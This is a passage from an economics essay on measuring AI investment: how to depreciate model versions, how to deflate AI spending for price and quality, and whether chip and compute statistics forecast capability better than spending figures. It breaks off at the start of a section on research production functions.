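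Using the true service life of AI models wouldn't fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that developers kept a version available for a median of 16 months, which by BEA's method gives a depreciation rate of 1.24 log points a year, or a 71 percent annual loss of value. But developers keep serving models long after most customers have left. They typically announced a version's retirement after 11 months. By then, its share had fallen to 2.5 percent of its peak, and it had earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue.

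The share of a developer's total spending that is net investment depends on how much goes into model versions and how much into capability it will reuse. No developer publishes this split. If all of Anthropic's $4.1 billion of research compute in 2025 went into versions, net investment was 24 percent of that spending, or about $1 billion. If half did, it was 42 percent, and if a tenth did, 57 percent. At the official depreciation rate for software, it would be 72 percent, or almost $3 billion.

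The low end of the range for versions may be closer to the truth. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more than ten times as much on research compute in 2025 as the estimated cost of the final training runs for that year's releases. But many of those cost estimates are uncertain, and some of the other spending must have gone into experiments useful for only one model.

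### Private losses and surviving knowledge

When customers leave a model for a rival's, its owner loses revenue but still knows how to build the model. The owner can use the same methods and data in its next model, and rivals may have learned some of those methods too. A capital stock designed to measure wealth should fall when this happens, but the lost revenue is no reason to lower a forecast of AI capability.

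Suppose two developers take turns releasing a better model every six months. Each model costs $1 billion and takes all of the previous one's customers. Only one model earns money at a time, so the industry's stock of model versions, valued at cost, stays at about $1 billion. Anyone who used that stock to predict capability would expect no progress, even though the best model improves twice a year.

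Economists noticed this problem in industrial research long before it arose in AI. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, studied patents in four European countries in the 1930s. Owners had to pay a rising annual fee to keep a patent, and presumably stopped paying when it earned less than the fee. Pakes and Schankerman used the rate at which owners gave up their patents to estimate that a patent's revenue fell by 0.25 log points a year, with a range from 0.18 to 0.36. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed 0.04 to 0.07, by analogy with machines.

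Pakes and Schankerman argued that the inventor's revenue fell because other people learned the idea and newer inventions replaced it, not because the knowledge had become less productive. Their data covered only revenue, so they couldn't test whether the knowledge stayed productive. Hall (2006), in *R&D, Productivity, and Market Value*, notes that Zvi Griliches, a pioneer in measuring the returns to research, wanted economists to distinguish a firm's private loss from society's loss of useful knowledge, which is "presumably much slower".

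*How High Are the Giants' Shoulders* (Caballero and Jaffe, 1993) suggests that knowledge loses its usefulness faster than firms lose their value, which is awkward for this argument. Using data on 567 large American firms from 1965 to 1981, the paper found that a firm that stopped inventing lost about 4 percent of its value a year relative to its industry. Based on how often new patents cited older ones, it estimated that knowledge became obsolete at an average of 7 percent a year over the twentieth century and at 10 to 12 percent by 1990.

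The two rates aren't closely comparable because they cover different periods, and a firm's value includes factories and brands as well as inventions. Citations can also make knowledge look obsolete while it is still in use, since inventors who cite the latest version of a method may still rely on ideas from the first. But the study is a good reason not to assume that knowledge lasts forever. Caballero and Jaffe also found that obsolescence depended more on the number of new ideas than on the passage of time, so knowledge about AI, where new ideas are frequent, probably becomes obsolete faster than the knowledge in an average patent.

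Hall (2007), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, got very different depreciation rates from two methods. Data on firms' output implied a rate near zero, while stock market values implied 20 to 40 percent a year. Both methods measure private returns, since the output data are individual firms' revenue, which depends on the prices they can charge. The first rate therefore can't be treated as the rate for knowledge and the second as the rate for private value. The disagreement mostly shows how hard it is to measure the depreciation of research.

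Research on spillovers, the effects of one firm's research on other firms, gives stronger support for separating private value from total benefit. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) distinguished firms that work on similar technology from firms that sell to the same customers. A firm tends to benefit from the first group's research, which it can learn from, and to lose sales because of the second group's. The paper used changes in tax incentives for research to isolate cause and effect. It found that the benefits outweighed the losses, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data to 2015 and estimated a return of 58 percent for society and 14 percent for the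 firm.

These studies show that a firm's private return can be a small part of what its research contributes, but they don't show how long that contribution lasts. They also predate today's AI industry, and spillovers would be smaller if AI developers were better than the firms studied at keeping their methods secret.

### Choosing a rate for forecasting

The rate of 3.2 log points is suitable for valuing the models a developer has on sale, but it's too high for a capability forecast. Even 0.5 to 0.7 may be too high, because it measures how fast a developer loses its lead, which can happen when rivals learn the same things. A forecaster needs the rate at which data and methods stop helping anyone build better models, and none of these studies measures that for AI. The official software rate of 0.40 may be closer to it than the measured rate for versions, although BEA chose 0.40 for an unrelated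 reason.

While spending grows steadily, the choice of depreciation rate affects the size of the stock but not its growth rate. This is because the stock is roughly a year's spending divided by g + d, where g is the growth rate of spending and d is the depreciation rate, as Hall's 2007 paper shows. The choice matters more when spending growth changes. If spending had long grown by 1.0 log point a year and then stayed flat for a year, the stock would grow in that flat year by 30 percent with a depreciation rate of 3.2, by 75 percent with 0.6 and by 82 percent with 0.40.

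A fixed depreciation rate is especially misleading if the pace of AI progress changes. If every developer stopped work on new models, a stock that depreciated at 3.2 log points a year would fall by 96 percent in a year, although the best model would be as capable as before. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, depreciation would stop, because competitors would no longer be improving. If capability instead grew twice as fast, the rate in the formula would double from 2.8 to 5.6 log points a year. With spending growth still at 1.0, the net share of investment in versions would fall from 26 to 15 percent, so the measured stock would shrink relative to spending while AI improved faster.

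## How should AI spending be adjusted for price and quality?

American spending on AI compute grew 2.42-fold in 2025. To work out how much more AI that money bought, statisticians have to divide that growth by the change in a deflator, a price index meant to hold quality constant. Economists disagree about what constant quality means for AI. Their estimates of the yearly fall in price run from 7 to 94 percent, which would put real growth between 2.6-fold and 40-fold.

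### Why the usual software indexes miss most of the improvement

One of the two main ways official statisticians price software is with an input-cost index, which tracks wages and other production costs. If programmers' pay rises by 3 percent, the index rises too, even if new tools let each programmer write twice as much. If an AI developer spent the same on chips and staff as last year but trained a far better model, the index would show no fall in price.

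A matched-model index tracks the price of the same product from one month to the next. Suppose a developer sells a model at $10 per million tokens and then releases a much better one, also at $10. The new model has no earlier price, so it enters the comparison only in its second month, when its price hasn't changed. The index stays flat, even though customers now get a much better model for the same price.

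The real market works much like this. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 monthly list prices for text and code models. From January 2025 to July 2026, a matched-model index fell 7 percent a year, while an index that held capability constant fell 40 percent a year. Half of the second index's decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing to the decline in those two months.

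Zhang and colleagues found that a model version's list price on the marketplace OpenRouter changed in only 3.5 percent of weeks. Their matched-model price index fell by 14 percent a year when every version counted equally. It rose by about 11 percent a year when versions were weighted by use, because the developers of two popular models had launched them at promotional prices and later charged more.

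Ordinary software with AI features has the same problem. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that the US consumer price index for software has no explicit quality adjustment, even though Excel with a language model is better than Excel without one. Bontadini and colleagues suggest comparing the price of Microsoft 365 with and without its AI assistant, but acknowledge that this would track only the premium Microsoft charges and miss any improvement in the assistant.

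### What each estimate holds constant

Bontadini and colleagues built their own index from the launch prices of frontier models between March 2023 and March 2026. They averaged each model's prices for the text it reads and the text it writes, then divided by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure that combines many benchmark results into one number. The adjusted price fell by 38.5 percent a year, compared with 24.5 percent without the adjustment. With only 19 observations, the 95 percent interval for the adjusted figure runs from 13.7 to 56.2 percent.

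They left out DeepSeek R1, which launched at $1.37 per million tokens (GPT-4 launched at $45), because they regarded it as a shock outside the normal trend. But Zhu attributes about a third of the February 2025 price fall to R1. If cheap newcomers cause much of the decline, an index that excludes them will probably fall too slowly.

Zhu and Zhang and colleagues used hedonic regression, which statisticians already apply to computers. This method estimates how much sellers charge for each characteristic of a product, and then how the price of a product with fixed characteristics changes over time. According to the blog Conversable Economist, the consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018 because a computer of 2005 quality became that much cheaper, though few people still wanted one.

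Zhu held capability constant, estimated from benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues also held constant a model's speed, how much text it can handle at once, whether it reasons before answering and whether its weights are public. They weighted each version by use and found that prices fell 71 percent a year. The weighting probably explains part of the difference between the two results. For 56 models whose use Zhu could observe in 2025, a similar index fell 86 percent a year unweighted and 95 percent weighted. The period covered also matters, since Zhu's main index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

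Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model in each performance band on OpenRouter. The price per token fell by 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, and adjusting for this lowered the annual price decline to 94 percent, or 16-fold.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) avoided that correction by measuring cost per question. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games falls 13-fold a year. For example, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) gives the full analysis, which starts in 2023.

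The last column of the table applies each estimate to spending that grows 2.42-fold in a year.

| Estimate | What it holds constant | Prices used | Fall per year | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bontadini and colleagues | ECI score, by division | Launch prices of 19 frontier models | 38.5% | 3.9-fold |
| Zhu | Capability, by regression | List prices, all models equal | 40% | 4-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Capability, speed and three other features, by regression | List prices, weighted by use | 71% | 8-fold |
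| Roodman and Bye | Score on a benchmark | Cheapest cost per question | 92% | 31-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Performance band, adjusted for longer answers | Cheapest model in each band | 94% | 40-fold |

Price estimates based on the cheapest adequate model fall fastest. They apply to a firm that classifies the same kind of document every year and always switches to the cheapest model that can do it. A firm that always uses the newest frontier model pays only slightly less per token each year but gets better answers. OpenRouter's customers were, on the whole, closer to the second firm, since the average price they paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year.

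How fast the cost falls also depends on how long models have been able to reach a given score. Roodman and Bye found that the cost falls 75-fold a year just after the first model reaches a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first developers to reach a score can briefly charge a premium. The rate also varies by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

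Nobody has yet measured the price of a completed task well. Zhu tried, and couldn't establish that it had fallen once capability was held constant. That result is only weak evidence against the 13-fold estimate, because the token counts behind it came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

### Real growth and the price of training

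Korinek and McKelvey used one deflator for running models and another for developing them. The development deflator is the relevant one for investment in model capital. They took it from research on algorithmic progress, which found that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

| Growth over the year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 2.5-fold | 2.4-fold |
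| Physical compute | 3.1-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Real investment in models | 8.8-fold | 8.9-fold |
| Real output of models in use | 39-fold | 39-fold |
| The two combined | 24-fold | 24-fold |
| Real AI GDP | 27-fold | 28-fold |

Better chips and better algorithms together imply that the price of model development fell by about 73 percent in 2025. Deflating spending on model development by the price of using models, instead of by this price, would raise measured growth from 8.9-fold to 39-fold.

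Bontadini and colleagues point out that in a competitive market the rent on an asset moves in line with its purchase price, as long as depreciation and the required return stay the same. They rely on this when they use token prices, which are the rent on a model, to stand in for the price of AI capital. The relationship may not hold, partly because developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed per answer tenfold takes between ten and a hundred times as much training compute. When developers do this, part of the fall in token prices is a return on the extra investment, so token prices overstate how much cheaper model capital has become.

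### Benchmark scores and economic value

Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP for 2025 is $251 billion in 2025 prices and $31.2 trillion in 2023 prices, which is more than the entire American economy produced in 2023. The second figure is so much larger because it is deflated by benchmark performance, and it does not measure the value of AI to its users.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and usefulness is uncertain. People often use a powerful model for a simple job, where a higher score adds nothing. Conversable Economist notes that extra speed and power may be worth little to users beyond some point. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound assumes that the improvements passed straight into final output, which would have added 2 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025.

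Market prices give some indication of what capability is worth. In the first year of Zhu's main estimate, sellers charged about 120 percent more for a model that was one standard deviation more capable. By the last year, the premium had shrunk to about 55 percent. Buyers may have come to value extra capability less, or competition may have forced sellers to charge less for it, and we can't tell which from list prices.

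AI prices also may not reflect what AI costs to supply. Korinek and McKelvey assumed that providers' profit margins stayed roughly constant. If developers were instead selling below cost to win customers, part of the measured fall in prices would be a subsidy, and that part would reverse when the subsidy ended.

### The problem with dividing by the ECI

The ECI has no natural zero. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but another pair of numbers would have worked as well. Dividing a price by an ECI score therefore doesn't give a price per unit of capability in the way that dividing by weight gives a price per kilogram.

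If the token price stays the same, moving from a model that scores 130 to one that scores 150 cuts the adjusted price by 13 percent. Adding 100 to every score would shrink that cut to 8 percent, and subtracting 100 would raise it to 40 percent, even though the models would be the same.

Dividing one score by another also makes steady progress look like a slowdown. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A 14-point gain is a 10 percent improvement on a score of 140, but only 8 percent on a score of 175.

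The 38.5 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the ECI scale. The fastest growth in scores that Bontadini and colleagues describe is 15 points a year, or at most about 12 percent. Combined with a 24.5 percent fall in token prices, this gives a fall of about 33 percent. They also report that the token price fell from $45 to $21, or to about $8 after adjustment. That adjustment would require a 2.6-fold rise in the ECI score. Someone should check their calculation before using the result.

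Hedonic regression depends on the distances between capability scores but not on where the scale's zero is, so adding 100 to every score leaves its estimate of price change the same. Zhu tested the effect of distances by removing six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning their questions may have leaked into models' training data. The ranking of models barely changed, but the yearly fall in price shrank from 40 to 29 percent in the main estimate, and from 59 to 32 percent in a version that ignored measurement error. Without those benchmarks, the main estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a fall of zero. Two capability scales can therefore rank models in nearly the same order and still give very different deflators.

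### Circularity

A deflator based on capability causes a further problem for anyone who wants to predict capability. In the method that Bontadini and colleagues use, the deflator is the token price divided by the capability score, so:

real investment = spending × capability score / token price

Suppose spending doubles in each of two years and token prices don't change. The best model's score rises by 20 percent in the first year and not at all in the second, so measured real investment grows 2.4-fold in the first year and 2-fold in the second. A forecaster would see that AI improved more when real investment grew faster, but the difference in measured growth came entirely from the improvement in the score.

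The forecaster also couldn't calculate next year's real investment without already knowing next year's score. They could instead assume that the deflator keeps falling at its past rate, as Korinek and McKelvey do for algorithmic progress. But this multiplies growth by the same number every year, which makes the series steeper without adding information about which years will bring more progress.

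Using last year's real investment to predict this year's capability avoids the timing problem, but the forecast could still appear to work because capability tends to keep rising. A fair test would compare it with a forecast that only extends the past trend in capability.

This problem affects forecasts of diffusion much less, because they predict adoption, which isn't part of most of these deflators. Zhang and colleagues' index is a partial exception, since it weights models by use. Quality-adjusted prices suit forecasts of diffusion because a firm deciding whether to automate a job cares what that job would cost. For routine work to a fixed standard, the best guide is the price of the cheapest adequate model. That price will overstate the savings for firms that need the best model available or have to pay staff to check the model's work.

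For forecasts of capability, it's better to deflate spending by input prices. Suppose a developer spends 60 on compute and 40 on researchers in one year, then 140 and 70 in the next, while the price of a unit of compute falls by 23 percent and researchers' pay rises by 10 percent. At first-year prices, the second-year inputs are worth about 182 in compute and 64 in research time. Total spending has grown 2.1-fold and real inputs almost 2.5-fold, and neither figure depends on the resulting model's quality.

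This is close to the input-cost method, which measures software output poorly. It misses algorithmic progress, but that helps here because a forecaster can estimate algorithmic progress separately and see how uncertain it is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a rate of 3.2-fold a year for one science benchmark, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. A single deflator that combined algorithmic progress with chip prices would hide that range.

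A compute-only investment series also adds little to a chip count once it is deflated by input prices. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that the price of a unit of compute fell by 23 percent in 2025. Dividing the 2.42-fold growth in spending by 0.77 gives 3.1-fold growth, which is the growth in physical compute they started from.

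## Do compute and chip statistics track capability better than investment figures?

If compute spending adjusted for input prices is close to a chip count, a forecaster could count chips instead of measuring spending. This works if more computing power is the main reason models improve, but recent evidence suggests it may explain only about half of the improvement.

### Four measures of compute

| Measure | How analysts estimate it | Main source of error |
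|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Company accounts, analysts' reports, news coverage | Unreported sales, and chips that nobody has switched on yet |
| Installed capacity | Records of individual data centers | Missing sites |
| Training operations | Number of chips × speed × time × share of capacity in use | Developers rarely publish these numbers |
| Power use | Electricity supply, converted into chip-hours | Unknown mix of old and new chips |

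Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates chip sales for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and converts them into H100-equivalents. The estimated total had passed 15 million by January 2026. Those chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice New York City's consumption, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

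Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the global stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The records begin only in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, but the gaps matter little because chips from the past two years make up about 91 percent of a stock that grows 3.3-fold a year.

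But growth has slowed. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. The total stock can't keep growing 3.3-fold a year for long if sales grow only 2.5-fold. Over two years, the stock would grow 11-fold at the faster rate and about 6-fold at the slower one.

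Counting chips without adjusting for their power would be misleading. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, also by Josh You.

H100-equivalents are imperfect too, because they measure only arithmetic speed. Korinek and McKelvey note that counts of operations miss improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

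Records of individual sites are much less complete. Epoch AI's data on chip clusters cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*. Electricity consumption is a useful check because chips can't run without power, but replacing old chips with new ones can double a site's compute without increasing its consumption.

These measures can be badly inconsistent. Korinek and McKelvey's power-based estimate for the US in 2025 is 10.7 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold that year to 15 million at year-end, it averaged just under 9 million. The US can't have had more chips than the world, so at least one estimate is wrong or the two define an H100-equivalent differently.

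Training operations are the hardest to estimate from outside. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer runs 20,000 of them for 90 days at 40 percent of capacity, it performs about 6 × 10^25 operations. If the run instead takes 60 days at 30 percent, it performs half as many, and an outsider would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

### The case for compute

Compute still has advantages over investment figures, because it needs no price index and the data arrive quickly. Epoch AI published its estimate of Broadcom's third-quarter shipments on November 4, 2026, and updates its downloadable dataset daily (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Official figures on what American firms spend on AI may not appear until 2028.

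Outsiders can also check compute figures by comparing a chipmaker's sales with its customers' purchases or with the electricity available to run the chips. Epoch AI has started using customs records to estimate how AI chips are divided among countries. No similar check exists for a developer's spending on reorganizing its research teams.

The strongest argument for using compute to track capability is its record of predicting how well models perform. In 2020, Jared Kaplan helped show that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers increase the compute used to train it. These regularities, called scaling laws, let developers use small experiments to predict the result of a much larger training run.

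Compute also predicts benchmark results when methods stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. Its estimates imply that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are about 20 points apart.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

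Methods don't stay the same, so Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress had come from something other than compute. They used this equation:

C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability and F is the number of operations used to train it. The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is everything else, which they call algorithmic quality. They worked in four steps:

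1. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. The ECI uses the same approach with a different scale.
2. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in a family share the same data and methods, so they could attribute the larger models' advantage to compute. The average value of k was 0.168.
3. They used this k to calculate b for the other models. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year.
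4. They converted that rise into compute. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is about 6, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

The estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only 12 models. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold gain, while LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold gain. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Like total factor productivity, b is a residual, so it includes better data, better post-training (training after a model's first stage) and any errors in the compute estimates.

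We can use the same results to estimate how much capability growth came from algorithms. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale. About 0.30 units of that, or 54 percent, would have occurred with no increase in compute. Their range for this figure is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share could be anywhere from about 20 to 90 percent.

Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent capability growth. The evidence is that, by Anthropic's own records, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. Outsiders had usually overestimated the compute used, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure.

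Anthropic knows its own compute, so this is good evidence that public estimates were wrong. But the figure is only an upper limit for most models, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how fast Anthropic's training compute grew or to repeat the comparison with algorithms.

The disclosure also affects how we should read the sixfold estimate. If outsiders overestimated compute by the same factor for old and new models, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress would not change. If they overestimated it more for recent models, Ho and colleagues attributed some gains from better methods to compute, and the true rate is higher than their central estimate.

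The timing of recent progress also fits poorly with chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, around the time that growth in new chip capacity slowed. The chips sold in the 2023 surge may have taken months to install and use, which could explain the mismatch. The acceleration is uncertain, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds no acceleration on one of four capability measures. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method for detecting an acceleration gave a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average.

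### What training loss adds

Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Because loss is a result of pretraining and compute is only an input, a better method should lower the loss even if compute stays the same.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures for models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range is about 4 to 10 times.

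Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by 10 percent, loss falls from 1.00 to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, so each drop is smaller than the last. To make loss fall faster, a developer has to increase compute much faster or find better methods.

How surprising the acceleration is depends on how fast OpenAI's effective compute (operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) was growing before. Under a simple scaling law, loss falls seven times as fast if the logarithm of effective compute grows seven times as fast. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would now have to grow ten-million-fold a year, but if it had been growing by only 50 percent a year, 17-fold annual growth would be enough.

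The slower starting point seems more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once. If gw is right, chips bought earlier contributed to better models only after a delay, and the sudden improvement need not continue.

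Anthropic's figures, as reported by 机器之心, support the idea that the jump was mostly specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Its best unreleased model then reached 0.225 in November, which is a fall of 0.043 a year since April. That is about twice the earlier rate, but far less than seven times.

Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's loss figures come from a small test sample and that a change in how models divide up text may have affected them. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. The table gives figures reported by 机器之心. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and the loss figures are comparable only within a company.

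| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 was larger than its predecessors and had lower loss than o3, but o3 was much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these results are evidence against measuring only pretraining compute, not against measuring compute in general.

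The mismatch also occurs in the opposite direction, since the loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend in 2026 but the ECI did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

### What investment figures add

A final training run accounts for a small part of developers' spending. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 percent of capacity, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic spent about 30 times that on research compute in 2025. Much of the rest presumably paid for experiments.

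This explains how Kaplan can call compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research while arguing that training compute is a poor measure of capability. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. If so, a forecaster who tracked the largest training run would see no growth and would miss the additional experiments that show up in research spending.

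But a physical count of research compute would include those experiments too. Investment figures mainly add spending on researchers and data to such a count.

Adding staff costs to compute spending probably changes the growth rate only modestly. At the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, staff costs were a little over a third of spending on research compute. If a developer spends 100 on compute and 35 on staff, and over the next year compute spending triples while staff costs rise by half, total spending grows 2.6-fold instead of threefold. Including staff makes the figure more complete but not obviously a better predictor, because we don't know whether a dollar of research time contributes as much as a dollar of compute.

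Better data might matter more than better models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public datasets and published training methods from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the period, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined reduction is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, well below Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

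The difference isn't surprising, because Patel and Han studied only pretraining, with public methods and at most 10^19 operations. They caution that large models may benefit less from carefully filtered data, and that better model designs may be valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible.

Even if data is this important, investment figures may miss much of its contribution, because a dataset's cost is a poor measure of its usefulness. Much of the improvement came from larger collections of web pages and better ways to filter them, such as training a small program to predict which pages would help a model learn.

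### Scarcity raises spending without raising inputs

Spending can also rise without developers getting more for it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

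A hypothetical chipmaker can produce a million chips a year at a cost of $10,000 each. It sells them for $25,000 until a shortage pushes the price up to $35,000.

| | Chips sold | Price | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 1 million | $25,000 | $25 billion |
| During the shortage | 1 million | $35,000 | $35 billion |
| After new factories open | 2 million | $20,000 | $40 billion |

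Spending rises by 40 percent during the shortage, although developers receive the same number of chips as before. The additional $10 billion is all profit for the chipmaker. When the new factories open, the number of chips doubles but spending rises by only 14 percent. An investment series would therefore show much faster growth in the year when the number of chips was flat than in the year when it doubled.

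A good price index for chips would correct this, and Korinek and McKelvey avoid part of the problem by holding each chip's rent constant. Increases in researchers' pay are harder to correct for. Suppose only 500 people know how to manage the largest training runs, and developers bidding for them raise their average pay from $1 million to $3 million. The industry then spends another $1 billion a year on the same people doing the same work. A statistician who sees only the total might conclude that developers had hired more or better staff.

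High prices do show that developers expect chips and researchers to be worth a great deal, and over time those prices encourage manufacturers to build factories and students to enter the field. Spending is also informative about individual companies, because a developer that outbids its rivals gets more of the available chips. But for a forecast of the world frontier, moving a researcher between developers matters much less than training a new one.

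### Ideas and the comparison

Neither measure directly shows whether research has produced a good idea. Suppose two researchers spend a month developing a method that cuts the compute needed for training by a third. Investment figures include their pay and the cost of their experiments, and compute statistics include the chips they used. Both would be the same if the method had failed. Analysts find out about the success only later, when models perform better than expected for the compute used to train them.

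Ideas and compute are also hard to separate because some methods give large gains only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a model design that saves about 10 percent of compute in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If a developer adopts the design while scaling up, an analyst might credit the whole gain to algorithms, even though the developer needed the extra compute to get it. If compute stopped growing, progress might therefore slow more than the 54 percent share for algorithms suggests.

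| | Compute and chip statistics | Investment figures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most AI chips, but no researchers, data or methods | In principle everything a developer pays for, but staff and data costs are often missing |
| Timeliness | Quarterly estimates, often within weeks or months | Quarterly for some companies; official AI figures can take years |
| Stability of unit | Fairly good, though H100-equivalents miss gains in memory and connections | Poor, because chip margins, researchers' pay and the choice of deflator all affect it |
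| Link to capability | Strong when methods stay the same; perhaps half of recent frontier growth | Indirect, through whatever inputs the money buys |

Compute is a better starting point than investment figures for forecasting capability, mainly because analysts can measure it quickly and without a disputed price index. The most useful measure would be total research compute, including experiments and reinforcement learning, instead of chips sold or the largest training run. Such figures may become easier to get. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its measurements.

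A forecaster could then add the number of researchers instead of their pay. A headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as a leading expert, but it doesn't rise when developers bid against each other for the same people.

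## Can investment measures improve forecasts of AI capability?

Forecasters who count both compute and researchers need to combine them into one measure of research input. Growth accountants combine inputs by weighting each by its share of total cost, and growth economists relate research input to new discoveries with an equation called a research production function. As long as compute and staff both grow steadily, the combined measure would probably improve forecasts only slightly. It could help more as AI systems take over research work, but cost then becomes a poor guide to what each input contributes.

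### The research production function

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the function for an AI developer as:

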